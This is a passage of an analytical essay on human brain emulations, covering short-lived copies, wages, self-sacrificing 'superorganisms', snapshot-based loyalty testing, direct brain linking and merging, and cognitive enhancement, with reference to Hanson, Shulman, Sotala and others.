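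Shulman's remedy is to take a second snapshot after an emulation has learned the background. If an emulation spends five hours studying a lawsuit, and a hundred copies then spend an hour each on a hundred documents, the work takes 105 hours of computing instead of 100, and the gain is still about 4.8 times. The method would work well for reviewing contracts or answering customers. It would do little for a physicist who thinks about a problem for months, because her progress depends on what she remembers from the day before.

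Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and puts the saving lower, at a factor of two or three. Much of the difference arises because he expects emulations to be workaholics who might work 12 hours in 24. An emulation who works those hours at 80 percent of her peak already achieves 40 percent of the maximum, so spurs could improve on her by a factor of only 2.5. Hanson also notes that an employer who relies on spurs loses whatever they learn from their tasks. Even so, he thinks spurs would do most of the work.

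In a talk about the book, Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years. Each day a thousand copies of him do a thousand two-hour jobs, and only one copy continues to the next day. He remembers a life of leisure, although he and his copies spent about 99 percent of their total running time on plumbing. His customers would remember 999 conversations a day that he doesn't. For people who work closely together, Hanson suggests copying the whole team at once and ending all the copies together.

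The plumber's situation is strange, but none of this alters his brain, so he starts each job with the character he had in the snapshot.

### Why copying would push wages down

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, who would have to start without the original's job, spouse or possessions but could practise law. Hanson argues that the lawyer might well agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy could earn some minimum income. While fees are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of her hardware and repay it from her earnings. The lawyer therefore keeps agreeing, and each new copy lowers fees slightly, until they reach the lowest income at which she would accept another.

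Only a few lawyers need to reason this way, because those who refuse to copy themselves still have to compete with those who don't. Fees end up close to the lowest that any competent lawyer will accept, and copies of that lawyer make up a large share of all contract lawyers. Other professions are safe only for a while, since copies can borrow money to train for them.

Fees could stop falling because capable people no longer found such a life worth copying, or because they could no longer pay for their hardware. Hanson expects competition to favour people who will accept less and less, which would push wages towards the cost of hardware. *The Age of Em* puts almost all wages within about a factor of four of that cost once technicians have scanned a thousand competing workers and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds.

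An emulation would cost $8,000 per subjective hour on 2026 hardware, which puts that floor far above any ordinary salary, so emulations would not undercut human lawyers. If the hardware cost $15 an hour, four times that would be $60, less than a third of the $200 that a senior professional costs today. Human wages might rise before they fall. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a formal growth model, computers at first do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive at the rest. Wages can fall later, when computers do most jobs.

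Poor emulations need not be hungry or in pain, because a comfortable virtual house costs little to simulate. Total wealth would grow, and biological people who owned shares or land would probably gain. Those who owned nothing except their ability to work could starve unless someone insured or supported them.

The argument assumes that people are free to copy themselves. Hanson accepts that governments could restrict copying if they cooperated closely, but he thinks enforcement would take extensive surveillance. The argument also assumes that nothing cheaper than an emulation can do the work. The 1994 essay supposes that AI is hard, and the 2016 book assumes that machine AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Progress in AI since then has made that assumption hard to defend. If machine AI could draft contracts for less than the rent on an emulation's hardware,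 wages would fall anyway, and both emulated and biological lawyers would be out of work.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Hanson's lawyer regards her copies roughly as a parent regards children. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He argues that evolutionary pressure would favour such groups, because readiness to be deleted is extremely useful.

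A single machine that ran an emulation at five times human speed and restarted it from a saved copy after every subjective hour would delete about 44,000 copies a year. An operator could delete copies without their consent, but a copy who dreaded deletion would have reason to stall or try to escape. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion willingly. Their willingness would also let the group test training methods and brain alterations on thousands of copies and keep only the successes.

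A superorganism could use snapshots to decide whom to trust. Before giving anyone a sensitive post, it could run copies of her through psychological tests and staged temptations while monitoring the emulation software. Every later copy from the same snapshot would start with the motives that the tests had revealed. No human employer can examine a candidate so thoroughly, partly because people, unlike copies restored from the snapshot, remember earlier tests and adjust to them.

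The tests would still cover only the situations someone had thought to stage, and every copy would share any weakness they missed. An enemy who stole the snapshot could try bribes and lies on it thousands of times until one worked, then use that one on the entire police force.

Even a well-tested copy's loyalties may change as she gains experience. Shulman proposes limiting this drift by running each copy for only a short period, then replacing her with a fresh one from the same snapshot. But the snapshot becomes outdated. Each new copy of a guard saved in 2050 knows less about the world she is guarding than the copy before her. Eventually the group has to let someone live through the intervening years, take a new snapshot and repeat the tests.

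Shared motives would be especially valuable where courts are weak. Suppose a company has spent a fortune training a very productive emulation. If her copies can freely copy themselves, they will drive down their own wages, and the company won't recover its investment. Patents and copyright might help, but labour would be a much larger part of business costs than software is today, so people would be extremely tempted to pirate emulations. Members of a superorganism would limit their own numbers because they care about the group's profits.

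If wages barely cover the rent on hardware, an independent emulation can't pay more when the rent rises. A superorganism that gets even 10 percent more work out of each hour of computing can, so it can bid up the rent until independent workers can't afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. A country that banned them might then fall behind one that didn't. If economies doubled every few weeks, as Hanson predicts, that country would have little time to reverse the ban.

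In Shulman's military example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. In a society of self-concerned individuals, each would face a 90 percent chance of death. Shulman argues that a superorganism would regard the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions, since it could soon make more copies. If its economy doubled every three weeks, it would grow back from a tenth of its former size in about ten weeks.

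Backups weaken this contrast. A self-concerned emulation with a safely stored snapshot would lose only her recent memories, and she too could wait for new hardware. Hanson noted in 1994 that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, but he drew a much milder conclusion, that cheap soldiers are little evidence of whether attack is easier than defence. A superorganism would also have to survive those ten weeks without a third power attacking it. Still, a threat to kill people deters less when they don't mind dying, so a rival would have to threaten something else, such as the group's aims or its stored snapshots.

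Copies could also help keep the peace. Shulman imagines two hostile states, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, that want to ban a dangerous technology but can't trust each other's inspectors. They could form joint monitoring teams with copies from both sides. Each team would run inside an open-source program designed to prevent tampering. All its members would see the same sensor feeds, and any one of them could raise the alarm. Messages to the outside would be public and too short to contain a hidden message. The team would regularly return to its saved state and forget any military secrets it had seen, so a country could admit the inspectors without helping its enemy plan an attack.

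The arrangement depends on the program that protects the team. A host country that broke into it could question the other side's inspectors at leisure, or replace them. If engineers can make the program secure, Shulman thinks more and more superorganisms could join the arrangement until it became a singleton, a single authority able to prevent any threat to its own rule. The singleton could have perhaps one loyal copy watching each resident, and could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

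### Would people accept deletion?

Shulman supports this premise mainly with philosophy. A copy who is about to be deleted is in much the same position as a traveller imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine scans the traveller on Earth, destroys his body, and builds an exact replica on Mars. In a later version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. His replica, whom he can see on a screen, promises to look after his children and finish his book.

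Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. By this he meant the overlapping links of memory, character and intention that connect a person from one day to the next. A dying man has these links with his replica, so Parfit (1987) wrote in *A Response* that the man's prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival". Most people would find little comfort in being survived by a replica. Parfit admitted that he found his own view hard to believe, and that his old view of death returned whenever he forgot the arguments.

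Parfit also described taking sleeping pills that wipe out the memory of the last half-hour before sleep. He realised that if he solved a practical problem in that half-hour, he would have to write himself a letter about it, as if to another person. He once found such a letter under his razor. A short-lived copy would lose a similar stretch of experience, and would also have to leave notes for whoever came next. But people who take the pills expect to wake up in the morning. Their calm suggests that they don't mind forgetting half an hour, though they might feel differently if they believed that someone else would wake up in their place.

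When a copy is deleted, the survivor is her sibling, who shares her past up to the snapshot but not her last hour. The article *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's relation also holds between branches of this kind, but treats this as a difficulty for his theory. Shulman argues, more practically, that an emulation who expects to split into two and cares equally about both successors will want them to care about each other, and may use training to make sure that they do.

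Surveys of philosophers offer only modest support. In 2009, as Carroll (2009) reported in *Who Are You?*, 36.1 percent of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives the teletransporter, and 31.1 percent towards the view that the person dies. Shulman cited that survey. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, give the results of a second one, held in 2020:

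| Case | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The second survey covered a wider group of philosophers and counted answers differently, so Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing its figures with those of 2009. The question about emulation, the more relevant of the two, was new. About twice as many respondents answered "death" as answered "survival".

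This is less of a problem for Shulman's argument than it looks. Scanning destroys the brain, so people who think uploading would kill them will mostly stay away, and the first emulations will come disproportionately from the minority who disagree. An employer needs very few such people, because copies of one willing person can fill a million jobs. However, neither question asked about an hour-old copy whose sibling carries on, and a copy may no longer hold the opinion it gave in a questionnaire by the end of its hour.

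Shulman also compares copies to soldiers. He suggests that a soldier who would give her life for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He offers no evidence for this. A copy loses much less than a soldier, who gives up decades of life and memories that nobody else has. But the copy faces certain deletion, perhaps after a routine task such as checking a tax return, while most soldiers accept only a risk of death, usually in an emergency and alongside friends. Devotion to a cause might be enough to make a copy accept deletion after working as an arms treaty inspector, but a copy who checks tax returns would probably need to believe that nothing important ends when she is deleted.

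Hanson expects most copies to think of deletion as forgetting rather than death. He compares it to attending a party knowing that you won't remember it. He argues that a competitive economy will favour people who think this way, but he doesn't claim that they will be right.

Copying would make it unusually easy to test whether someone who accepts deletion in advance still accepts it when the time comes. An operator could run a thousand copies of a volunteer who says she accepts deletion to the end of her shift and count how many change their minds. People's views on survival vary so much that some volunteers would probably stand by their decision, but nobody yet knows how many.

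### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) replied that shared values are harder to achieve and less useful than Shulman supposes. He pointed out that in nature and in human history, small units share values much more closely than large ones do. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species, and the members of a firm agree more than the citizens of a nation. People with identical values can still coordinate badly. If copying did make shared values easier to achieve, Hanson would expect somewhat larger organisations, but not one that covered the world.

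He also thinks that resets would stifle innovation. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. A superorganism that keeps returning to a single snapshot therefore gets a worker who is decent at every job but worse at each than a specialist.

His main alternative is a contract in which an emulation agrees to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including what she will own and that she will end when she can no longer pay for her hardware. Accepting such a deal requires much less than devotion to a group. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway, to protect their members from theft or enslavement by outsiders, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

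Part of Hanson's reply doesn't apply to Shulman's method. Hanson supposes that Shulman pictures values as a small file, and objects that they may not separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. They don't need to, because loading a snapshot copies the whole mind, including its values, wherever the brain stores them. The history of firms and nations is also an uncertain guide, because none of them could staff itself with copies of one person.

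But if values can't be separated from the rest of the mind, a superorganism can't add a specialist's new skills to an old, trusted snapshot and has to test the specialist from scratch. Suppose the tests take 10,000 subjective hours. They would cost $80 million at $8,000 an hour, but only $150,000 at $15 an hour, or 15 cents for each of a million copies. With cheap hardware, a superorganism could keep thousands of tested specialists, and Hanson's objection would apply mainly to research and other work in which knowledge changes faster than specialists can be tested.

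Hanson's case for contracts is stronger for ordinary work. If independent emulations can agree in advance to run copies that last an hour, they also gain from restarts, and superorganisms lose their largest advantage in the market. The two writers disagree less here than they seem to, because Shulman's argument doesn't depend on why a copy accepts deletion, and Hanson's emulations accept it every day.

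Their real disagreement is about places where nobody can enforce a contract, such as relations between rival states or the inner circle of a government. Known motives matter most there. Guards and inspectors also need reliability more than invention, so resets would do little harm to their work. Superorganisms therefore look more likely to take over policing, armies and the civil service than the whole economy. Shulman predicts a wider takeover, though whoever controlled the police and the army might not need to control the rest of the economy.

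### Copies as a collective superintelligence

Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence requires the group to far outperform any that exists now. Reaching that level through numbers alone would take some time. On the assumptions of the restart example, an emulation running at five times human speed would do the work of 25 ordinary people. All the AI chips expected in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, which would do the work of 50,000 people, no more than a large company employs. With 540 times as much memory, the improvement between the two supercomputers compared earlier, the emulations would do the work of 27 million people, and every emulation could be a copy of somebody at the top of her field.

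Copies would also work together better than strangers do. An architect today has to explain her idea to engineers who may misunderstand it. Hanson imagines a designer who conceives a large system and then splits into copies, each of whom works out one part while remembering the original idea. He thinks emulations could use this method to design larger and more coherent systems than people can.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n people estimate something, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

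σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0.8, a million copies reduce the variance only to 0.8σ², about what 1.25 independent people would achieve. If ρ is 0.2, they do about as well as five independent people. Nobody knows what ρ would be for copies of one person, and it would fall as they gained different experience. Hanson conceded in 1994 that families of copies might do badly in creative trades, and in *The Age of Em* he expects teams to mix people with different styles of thinking. A good collective would therefore need copies of many different people, which makes it harder to select and test every member.

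Correlated errors matter less when a correct answer is easy to recognise. A thousand copies of a mathematician could each try a different route to a proof, and one success would be enough. Large engineering projects can also be split among many workers, and human organisations already build aircraft that no single employee fully understands. A big, fast and well-organised population of copies could probably far outperform any existing group at such work, even though each copy would still be an ordinary human mind apart from its unusual attitude to being deleted.

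Copying a mind would help much less with a problem that one mind has to grasp as a whole. If understanding some theory requires holding more ideas together than any human can, a million copies of the best physicist would not understand it either. They might still find the theory by trial and error, or write software that finds it, but they would have to trust a result that none of them could follow.

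## Communication and merging between emulated minds

A million emulated copies of a physicist might not need to explain their ideas to one another in words, because their brains would be data on computers and could exchange signals directly. Linked in this way, the copies might together grasp a theory too large for any one of them.

### How slow speech is

Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister include that figure in their survey of human performance, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), and put deliberate behaviour in general at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, types ten characters a second, which comes to about 10 bits because readers can guess most letters of English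 from the text before them, leaving only about one bit per character. A champion who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds took in 11.8 bits a second.

Speech is probably not as far ahead of typing as these figures suggest. Coupé's team measured how predictable each syllable is from the one before it, while the typing estimate uses all the preceding text. The typing method gives about 13 bits a second for English narration.

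Computers are incomparably faster. A snapshot of an emulation might fill about 3 petabytes, or 2.4 × 10^16 bits, and the fastest links in data centres carry around a terabit (10^12 bits) a second:

by speech: 2.4 × 10^16 / 39 ≈ 6.2 × 10^14 seconds, or about 20 million years

by terabit link: 2.4 × 10^16 / 10^12 = 24,000 seconds, or about 6.7 hours

But an emulated mind could communicate an idea without sending a whole brain. Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information a brain could store and how much a person could learn, and both amounts are far smaller than a snapshot of the whole brain.

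| What is sent | Bits | By speech | By terabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of an emulation | 2.4 × 10^16 | 20 million years | 6.7 hours |
| Strength of every synapse, at 5 bits each | 5 × 10^14 | 400,000 years | 8 minutes |
| Everything learned in 100 years at 10 bits a second | 3 × 10^10 | 26 years | 0.03 seconds |

The last row assumes that people never learn faster than they can show on a test. Zheng and Meister consider whether unconscious learning might be faster, but find no convincing explanation of how it could be. If they are right, a lifetime's learning would fit on a memory stick. But a brain spreads that learning across trillions of synapses, and nobody knows how to separate it from the rest.

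### Why a brain state is not a message

Each brain encodes concepts in its own way. Two people may both know what a violin is, but different neurons respond when they think of one, and each pattern gets its meaning from its connections to the rest of that person's brain. If a computer imposed one person's pattern on the other's neurons, it would probably produce meaningless activity.

Experiments on reading language from brain scans show how much these codes differ between people. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas trained a program to recover the gist of stories from a listener's brain activity. It needed about 16 hours of scans from each person, and a version trained on other people's brains did barely better than chance. Two years later Tang and Alexander Huth adapted such a program to new people with about an hour of scanning each, by matching their brain responses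 to those of people already scanned during the same stories or silent films. Translation between brains therefore seems possible, at least for the gist of a story, but it requires first working out how activity in one brain corresponds to activity in another.

Sotala attributes misunderstandings to differences in how people map words to concepts. Copies of one person would start with the same mapping, so Sotala expects them to misunderstand each other less often. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, Sotala (2009) called copies "standardized" and argued that once engineers find a way for two of them to share knowledge, they can soon extend it to all copies of that person.

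The shared code would not last indefinitely. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported that when mice repeatedly ran a familiar maze, the neurons active at each point changed considerably over several weeks. Copies might similarly drift apart even if they learned little, so engineers would have to keep updating the dictionary between them.

Minds are also limited in what they can do with a message. Elon Musk has said that brain implants from his company Neuralink should let people communicate with computers faster than they can with their fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and could use a telephone instead. They think the bottleneck is central thought, which handles one task at a time. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious. Existing measurements all come from people using their natural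 bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible. But Jiang points out that a brain also contains words a person is considering but won't say, and actions she has prepared but will cancel. If a device has to wait for her to confirm what she means, her own decisions limit its speed.

Linked emulations might avoid part of this limit. One emulation could use another's memories as she uses her own, without anyone first turning them into a message. That would require a much closer connection than sending thoughts does.

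### Joining two brains

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, use the term "mind coalescence" for directly connecting two or more brains until they share information or become one mind. As an example of the benefits, they imagine joining an economist to a physicist. Only someone who knows both subjects well might see a useful parallel between them. In conversation neither expert would know what to ask about, but a joined mind could notice the parallel as easily as a person connects two of her own memories.

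Sotala and Valpola model the joining of two brains on the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two halves. Surgeons have cut it in some patients with severe epilepsy to stop seizures spreading from one side to the other. Sotala and Valpola describe these split-brain patients as having two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Joining two brains would reverse the operation, and they think it would take at least millions of connections.

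A computer network could easily carry as much data between two emulated minds as the corpus callosum carries between the brain's hemispheres. Zheng and Meister estimate that a neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits a second, so the corpus callosum might carry 2 to 2.5 gigabits a second. A terabit link could carry about 400 times as much.

The comparison with split-brain patients is less secure than it was in 2012. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report an object anywhere in their field of view, in words or with either hand, but could not compare objects shown on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that cutting the fibres between the halves of the brain had divided perception but left one conscious person. If so, these fibres carry information between the halves but may not be what makes them one mind. Adding similar fibres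 between two brains might not make one mind either.

Sotala and Valpola consider three ways to connect minds. The first is to wire two living brains together, but the implants they describe had at most about a hundred electrodes, and a million connections would need ten thousand times as many. The second is an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that becomes part of a person's thinking over months or years and then connects to other people's exocortices. The third is to emulate both people first. An engineer could then connect a neuron in one brain to a neuron in the other much as she would connect two neurons in the same brain.

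The exocortex depends on the strong assumption that nearly all of the cortex runs variations of one algorithm. If it does, engineers need to reproduce only that algorithm. As their main evidence, Sotala and Valpola cite an experiment in which surgeons redirected signals from the eyes of newborn animals to the brain's hearing area, which then developed responses to images. (They say the animals were kittens, but the experiment used ferrets.) They also cite mice that could distinguish more colours after geneticists added a single pigment gene.

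Neuroscientists now read some of this evidence differently. The rewired ferrets' map of visual features was less orderly than a normal one. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that classic cases of this kind show the brain using abilities it already had, rather than turning one area into another. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared two distant areas of mouse cortex and found that they shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but that most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one. These results fit a common plan with substantial local differences better than a single interchangeable algorithm, which makes a general-purpose exocortex look harder to build.

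Emulations could do without it, because an emulated brain already contains every local variation, but they would still face the problem of attention. Sotala and Valpola explain attention by "biased competition". When an area of cortex could represent several things, signals from neighbouring areas favour one of them. The area then supports the same choice elsewhere, until most of the cortex is concerned with one object. Two brains with enough connections between them would presumably settle on one object too.

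Joining two minds would be a disadvantage for many kinds of work if the joined mind had only one focus of attention. Two separate physicists can pursue two ideas at once, but a joined pair could pursue only one, though with both sets of knowledge. Sotala and Valpola hope that an exocortex could keep several trains of thought from interfering while they all draw on the same memories. Nobody has shown how a brain could do this. Until someone does, joining minds would suit problems that depend on combining knowledge, and ordinary teams would remain better at work they can divide.

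### What linked brains have done so far

Brain-to-brain communication in people is far more limited than what emulated minds might achieve. BrainNet, which researchers at the University of Washington described in 2019, connected three people who played a simple version of Tetris. Two of them could see the screen and decided whether to rotate a block. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision, and a magnetic pulse to the third player's visual cortex produced a flash for "rotate". The third player then made the move using scalp electrodes. Five groups chose correctly 81.25 percent of the time on average. A yes-or-no choice with that accuracy conveys about 0.3 bits if both answers are equally common.

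Brain-computer interfaces still transmit information more slowly than healthy hands. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that turned imagined handwriting into 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of their expert typist. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), users of a non-surgical device transmitted less than 0.5 bits a second, compared with roughly 5 to 6 using a mouse. These devices help people who can't move or speak, but their results don't yet show whether a direct link could be faster than speech.

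The closest natural case is a pair of Canadian twins, Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006 with their heads joined. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most signals from the senses to the cortex. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. Susan Dominus wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista ate it. The girls nevertheless had different tastes and personalities.

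Most public evidence about the twins comes from observations by people who know them, and there is only one such pair. They also grew up with the connection, whereas emulated adults would have to learn to use one. Still, two people can apparently share sensations for years and remain two people. A connection between their cortices might have a very different effect, because memories and plans depend on the links between cortical areas.

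### Moving skills and memories

An emulation might want another's knowledge without the rest of her mind. Sotala suggests that digital minds could package skills as self-contained modules, so that once one learned to fly a plane, all of them could. This works only to the extent that a brain keeps its skills separate. Reading a chart, for instance, draws on vision, language and general knowledge that the pilot also uses for other tasks.

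Jiang gives reasons to doubt that anyone could write a physical skill into another person's brain. A pianist's control of her fingers depends on her hand size, muscle strength, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes. A pattern copied from her brain would not match these traits in someone else. She acquired the skill by adjusting her whole body and nervous system together over years, and the recipient would have to repeat at least some of that adjustment. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

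Much of this objection doesn't apply to transfers between copies of the same emulation. Two copies of a pianist can have identical virtual hands, and their brains began with the same wiring, so one copy's adjustments should mostly fit the other. Transfer from a pianist to an unrelated emulation would be far harder, because someone would have to translate the changes into another brain's code and fit them to another body. It might be easier to let the recipient practise at high speed. The simplest alternative is to copy the pianist's whole mind, including the personality.

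### Bringing copies back together

Copies who had done different work might want to merge back into one person, who would then have the experience of them all. Hanson's emulated plumber keeps the memories of only one of the thousand copies who do his two-hour jobs each day. If he could keep them all, he would gain 2,000 hours of experience, about a working year, every day. A scientist who could do the same with experiments or failed proofs might become much better than any human at noticing patterns in them.

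Talking would be too slow for the copies to share what they learn. At 10 bits a second, a copy could learn at most 72,000 bits from each job, which would take half an hour to recite. The plumber would need more than 500 hours to hear from the other 999 copies.

Sotala and Valpola propose combining the changes in the synapses directly. Suppose w₀ is the strength of a synapse in the original snapshot, and w_A and w_B are its strengths in two copies at the end of the day. The simplest rule adds both changes to the original:

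w_merged = w₀ + (w_A − w₀) + (w_B − w₀)

If the original strength was 10 and only the first copy changed it, to 14, adding both copies' changes to the original gives the right answer, 14. But if both copies learned the same thing and raised it to 14, the result is 18, which is too strong. Averaging the two copies' strengths would correctly give 14 in that case, but would give 12 when only one copy had changed. If one copy raised the strength to 14 and the other lowered it to 7, adding the changes gives 11, which might preserve neither memory. The right rule depends on what each change was for, which can't be determined from the number alone.

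Research on artificial neural networks gives some reason to think that copies of an emulated mind could be merged. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained copies of one network on different tasks, added up the changes to their connections, and obtained a single network that did well on several of the tasks, though performance fell as they added more. The method relied on a shared starting point, which copies of an emulation would also have. But a brain keeps changing its connections and growing new ones as it runs, and it needs a careful balance between excitation and inhibition. Merging errors might therefore do more harm in a brain than in an image classifier, for example by causing a seizure.

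Engineers would have to solve at least four problems before anyone should rely on such a merger. They would need to match synapses that had formed since the copies separated, and to distinguish new knowledge from ordinary drift. They would also need to keep track of which copy did what, since the merged person might otherwise remember being in two places at once. Finally, they would have to test abilities and feelings that the copies had no reason to use while apart. Willing copies could help test the methods. Merging would be easier after a short separation than a long one, and copies who had lived apart for twenty years might be no easier to merge than siblings.

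### Privacy, disagreement and the merged person

Sotala and Valpola call the product of merging Albert and Bob "Albob". He remembers both childhoods and may feel that he is both men. On some theories of personal identity he is, because he has psychological links to each. On others, one person can't be identical to two different people, so Albert and Bob no longer exist and Albob is someone new. The question would need a legal answer, and Sotala and Valpola ask whether Albob must keep Bob's contracts, who is bound if Albob signs a contract and then splits, and whether forcing a merger on someone would be murder.

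Albert would also lose his privacy, and so would anyone who had confided in him. Bob would discover what Albert thinks, including impulses that Albert notices and rejects. Jiang distinguishes such activity in a brain from what its owner chooses to express. If partners could choose which memories to share, or had to approve each exchange, most of that privacy might survive, but the connection would become slower and less useful.

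Strangers would find it harder to trust one another than copies would. Sotala argued in 2009 that members of a copied family could trust one another as much as they trust themselves, which would make connecting easier. But a connection could transmit damage. Sotala and Valpola imagine an enemy building a mind with hidden flaws and sending it to join a rival group.

Merging could end a disagreement without settling who was right. If biased competition decides what a joined mind believes, the view with stronger signals may win over the one with better evidence. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) list psychological domination, loss of identity and loss of mental privacy among the possible harms of merging minds. Sotala and Valpola describe a case in which the disagreement survives. Two minds merge because both want to promote communism, then discover that one is a Leninist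 and the other a Maoist, and want to separate.

Separate minds are also useful for catching errors. Sotala's 2009 post describes an airline crew in which several people hear the same instruction from air traffic control, so the co-pilot can repeat any part the captain misses. Sotala uses the crew to show that a group can process information as a single system, and expects the most closely connected groups to win. But the crew catches errors because its members listen separately. If the captain and co-pilot shared one focus of attention, they might both miss the same words. Adding more linked minds, or more copies of one person, would do little to improve accuracy if they all made the same mistakes.

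John Danaher, a legal scholar, thinks a merged society could still be a good one. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, which he wrote with Petersen, argues that people should be open to changes in what they value, and that such a society might allow a new kind of flourishing. The philosopher Sven Nyholm takes the sceptical side in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2021). He concentrates on whether the idea makes sense and whether merging would be good, and mostly sets aside doubts about the technology.

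Danaher is right that attachment to individuality might be a habit people could outgrow. But friendship, promises and forgiveness all seem to need at least two people, so a society that merged completely would lose them. Partial connections, like the one between the Hogan twins, might offer some of the intimacy of merging with less of that loss.

The debate also raises the possibility that merging is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that nobody can rationally evaluate before having it. As an emulation, Albert could send a copy of himself to merge with a copy of Bob, then ask the resulting Albob what it was like. But the merger would already have changed Albob's values, so Albert would have to decide how much weight to give any approval from Albob.

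## How emulations could improve their own intelligence

An emulated physicist who ran on faster hardware or was copied would still have the same brain that technicians had scanned. To understand a theory too complex for any human, she might have to change that brain. If the changes went far enough, she would become a quality superintelligence, Bostrom's term for a mind that thinks better rather than just faster.

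Bostrom argues in his book that intelligence could rise above the human level. People born with amusia can't recognise a simple tune, though they think normally in most other ways, so recognising tunes must take particular circuits as well as general brainpower. There may be equally useful talents that no human has, because nobody's brain contains the circuits for them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, suggests listing such talents as a research project.

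An emulation would be easy to experiment on. An engineer could change any neuron in the model, watch what happened, and restore an earlier snapshot if the change did harm. No human emulation exists, so the evidence about likely gains comes from biological brains.

### Imitating drugs, surgery and genes

Shulman suggests altering the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. An engineer could imitate a drug by adjusting how strongly certain receptors respond. She could limit the change to one part of the brain and end it at any moment. But the model would have to include those receptors, and a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons has none.

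The drugs that healthy people take to think better don't help much. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared a drug with a placebo in adults who had slept normally. Averaged across mental tasks, modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, by 0.21. Dextroamphetamine had no measurable effect. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, 0.21 would be about three points, although these tasks measure narrower abilities than an IQ test. Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

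A physicist struggling with a large theory most needs working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind and manipulate them. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) pooled 48 studies with 1,409 participants and found that stimulants had small benefits overall. Roberts and colleagues report that it found no significant benefit for working memory. In their own, slightly more encouraging analysis, modafinil improved people's ability to update what they were holding in mind by 0.28 standard deviations.

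An emulation who altered her own brain would need objective tests, because she could feel sharper without thinking any better. In the trial described in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug improved volunteers' sense of wellbeing but not their test results, though many had already scored close to the maximum on the attention tests. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that such drugs do no more for healthy people than sleep, exercise or training, and an operator who restarts emulations from a rested snapshot already gets the benefit of sleep.

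The drug studies suggest that no simple change to the brain makes people much cleverer. They don't set an upper limit on how much emulations could improve their intelligence, though, because a drug spreads through the whole brain, whereas an engineer could try millions of finer adjustments.

There is less evidence about surgery, because surgeons rarely operate on healthy brains to improve them. Geneticists have linked hundreds of common gene variants to test scores, but each has a tiny effect, and many probably act while the brain is growing. To give an emulated adult the benefit of such a variant, engineers would have to work out how it would have changed the finished brain, and then rebuild the emulation to match.

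### Adding neurons, senses and modules

An emulated brain doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so engineers could add neurons to it. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Different ways of choosing and analysing the studies gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective reporting had probably inflated the results somewhat. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* notes that studies with better intelligence tests have produced correlations of up to 0.39.

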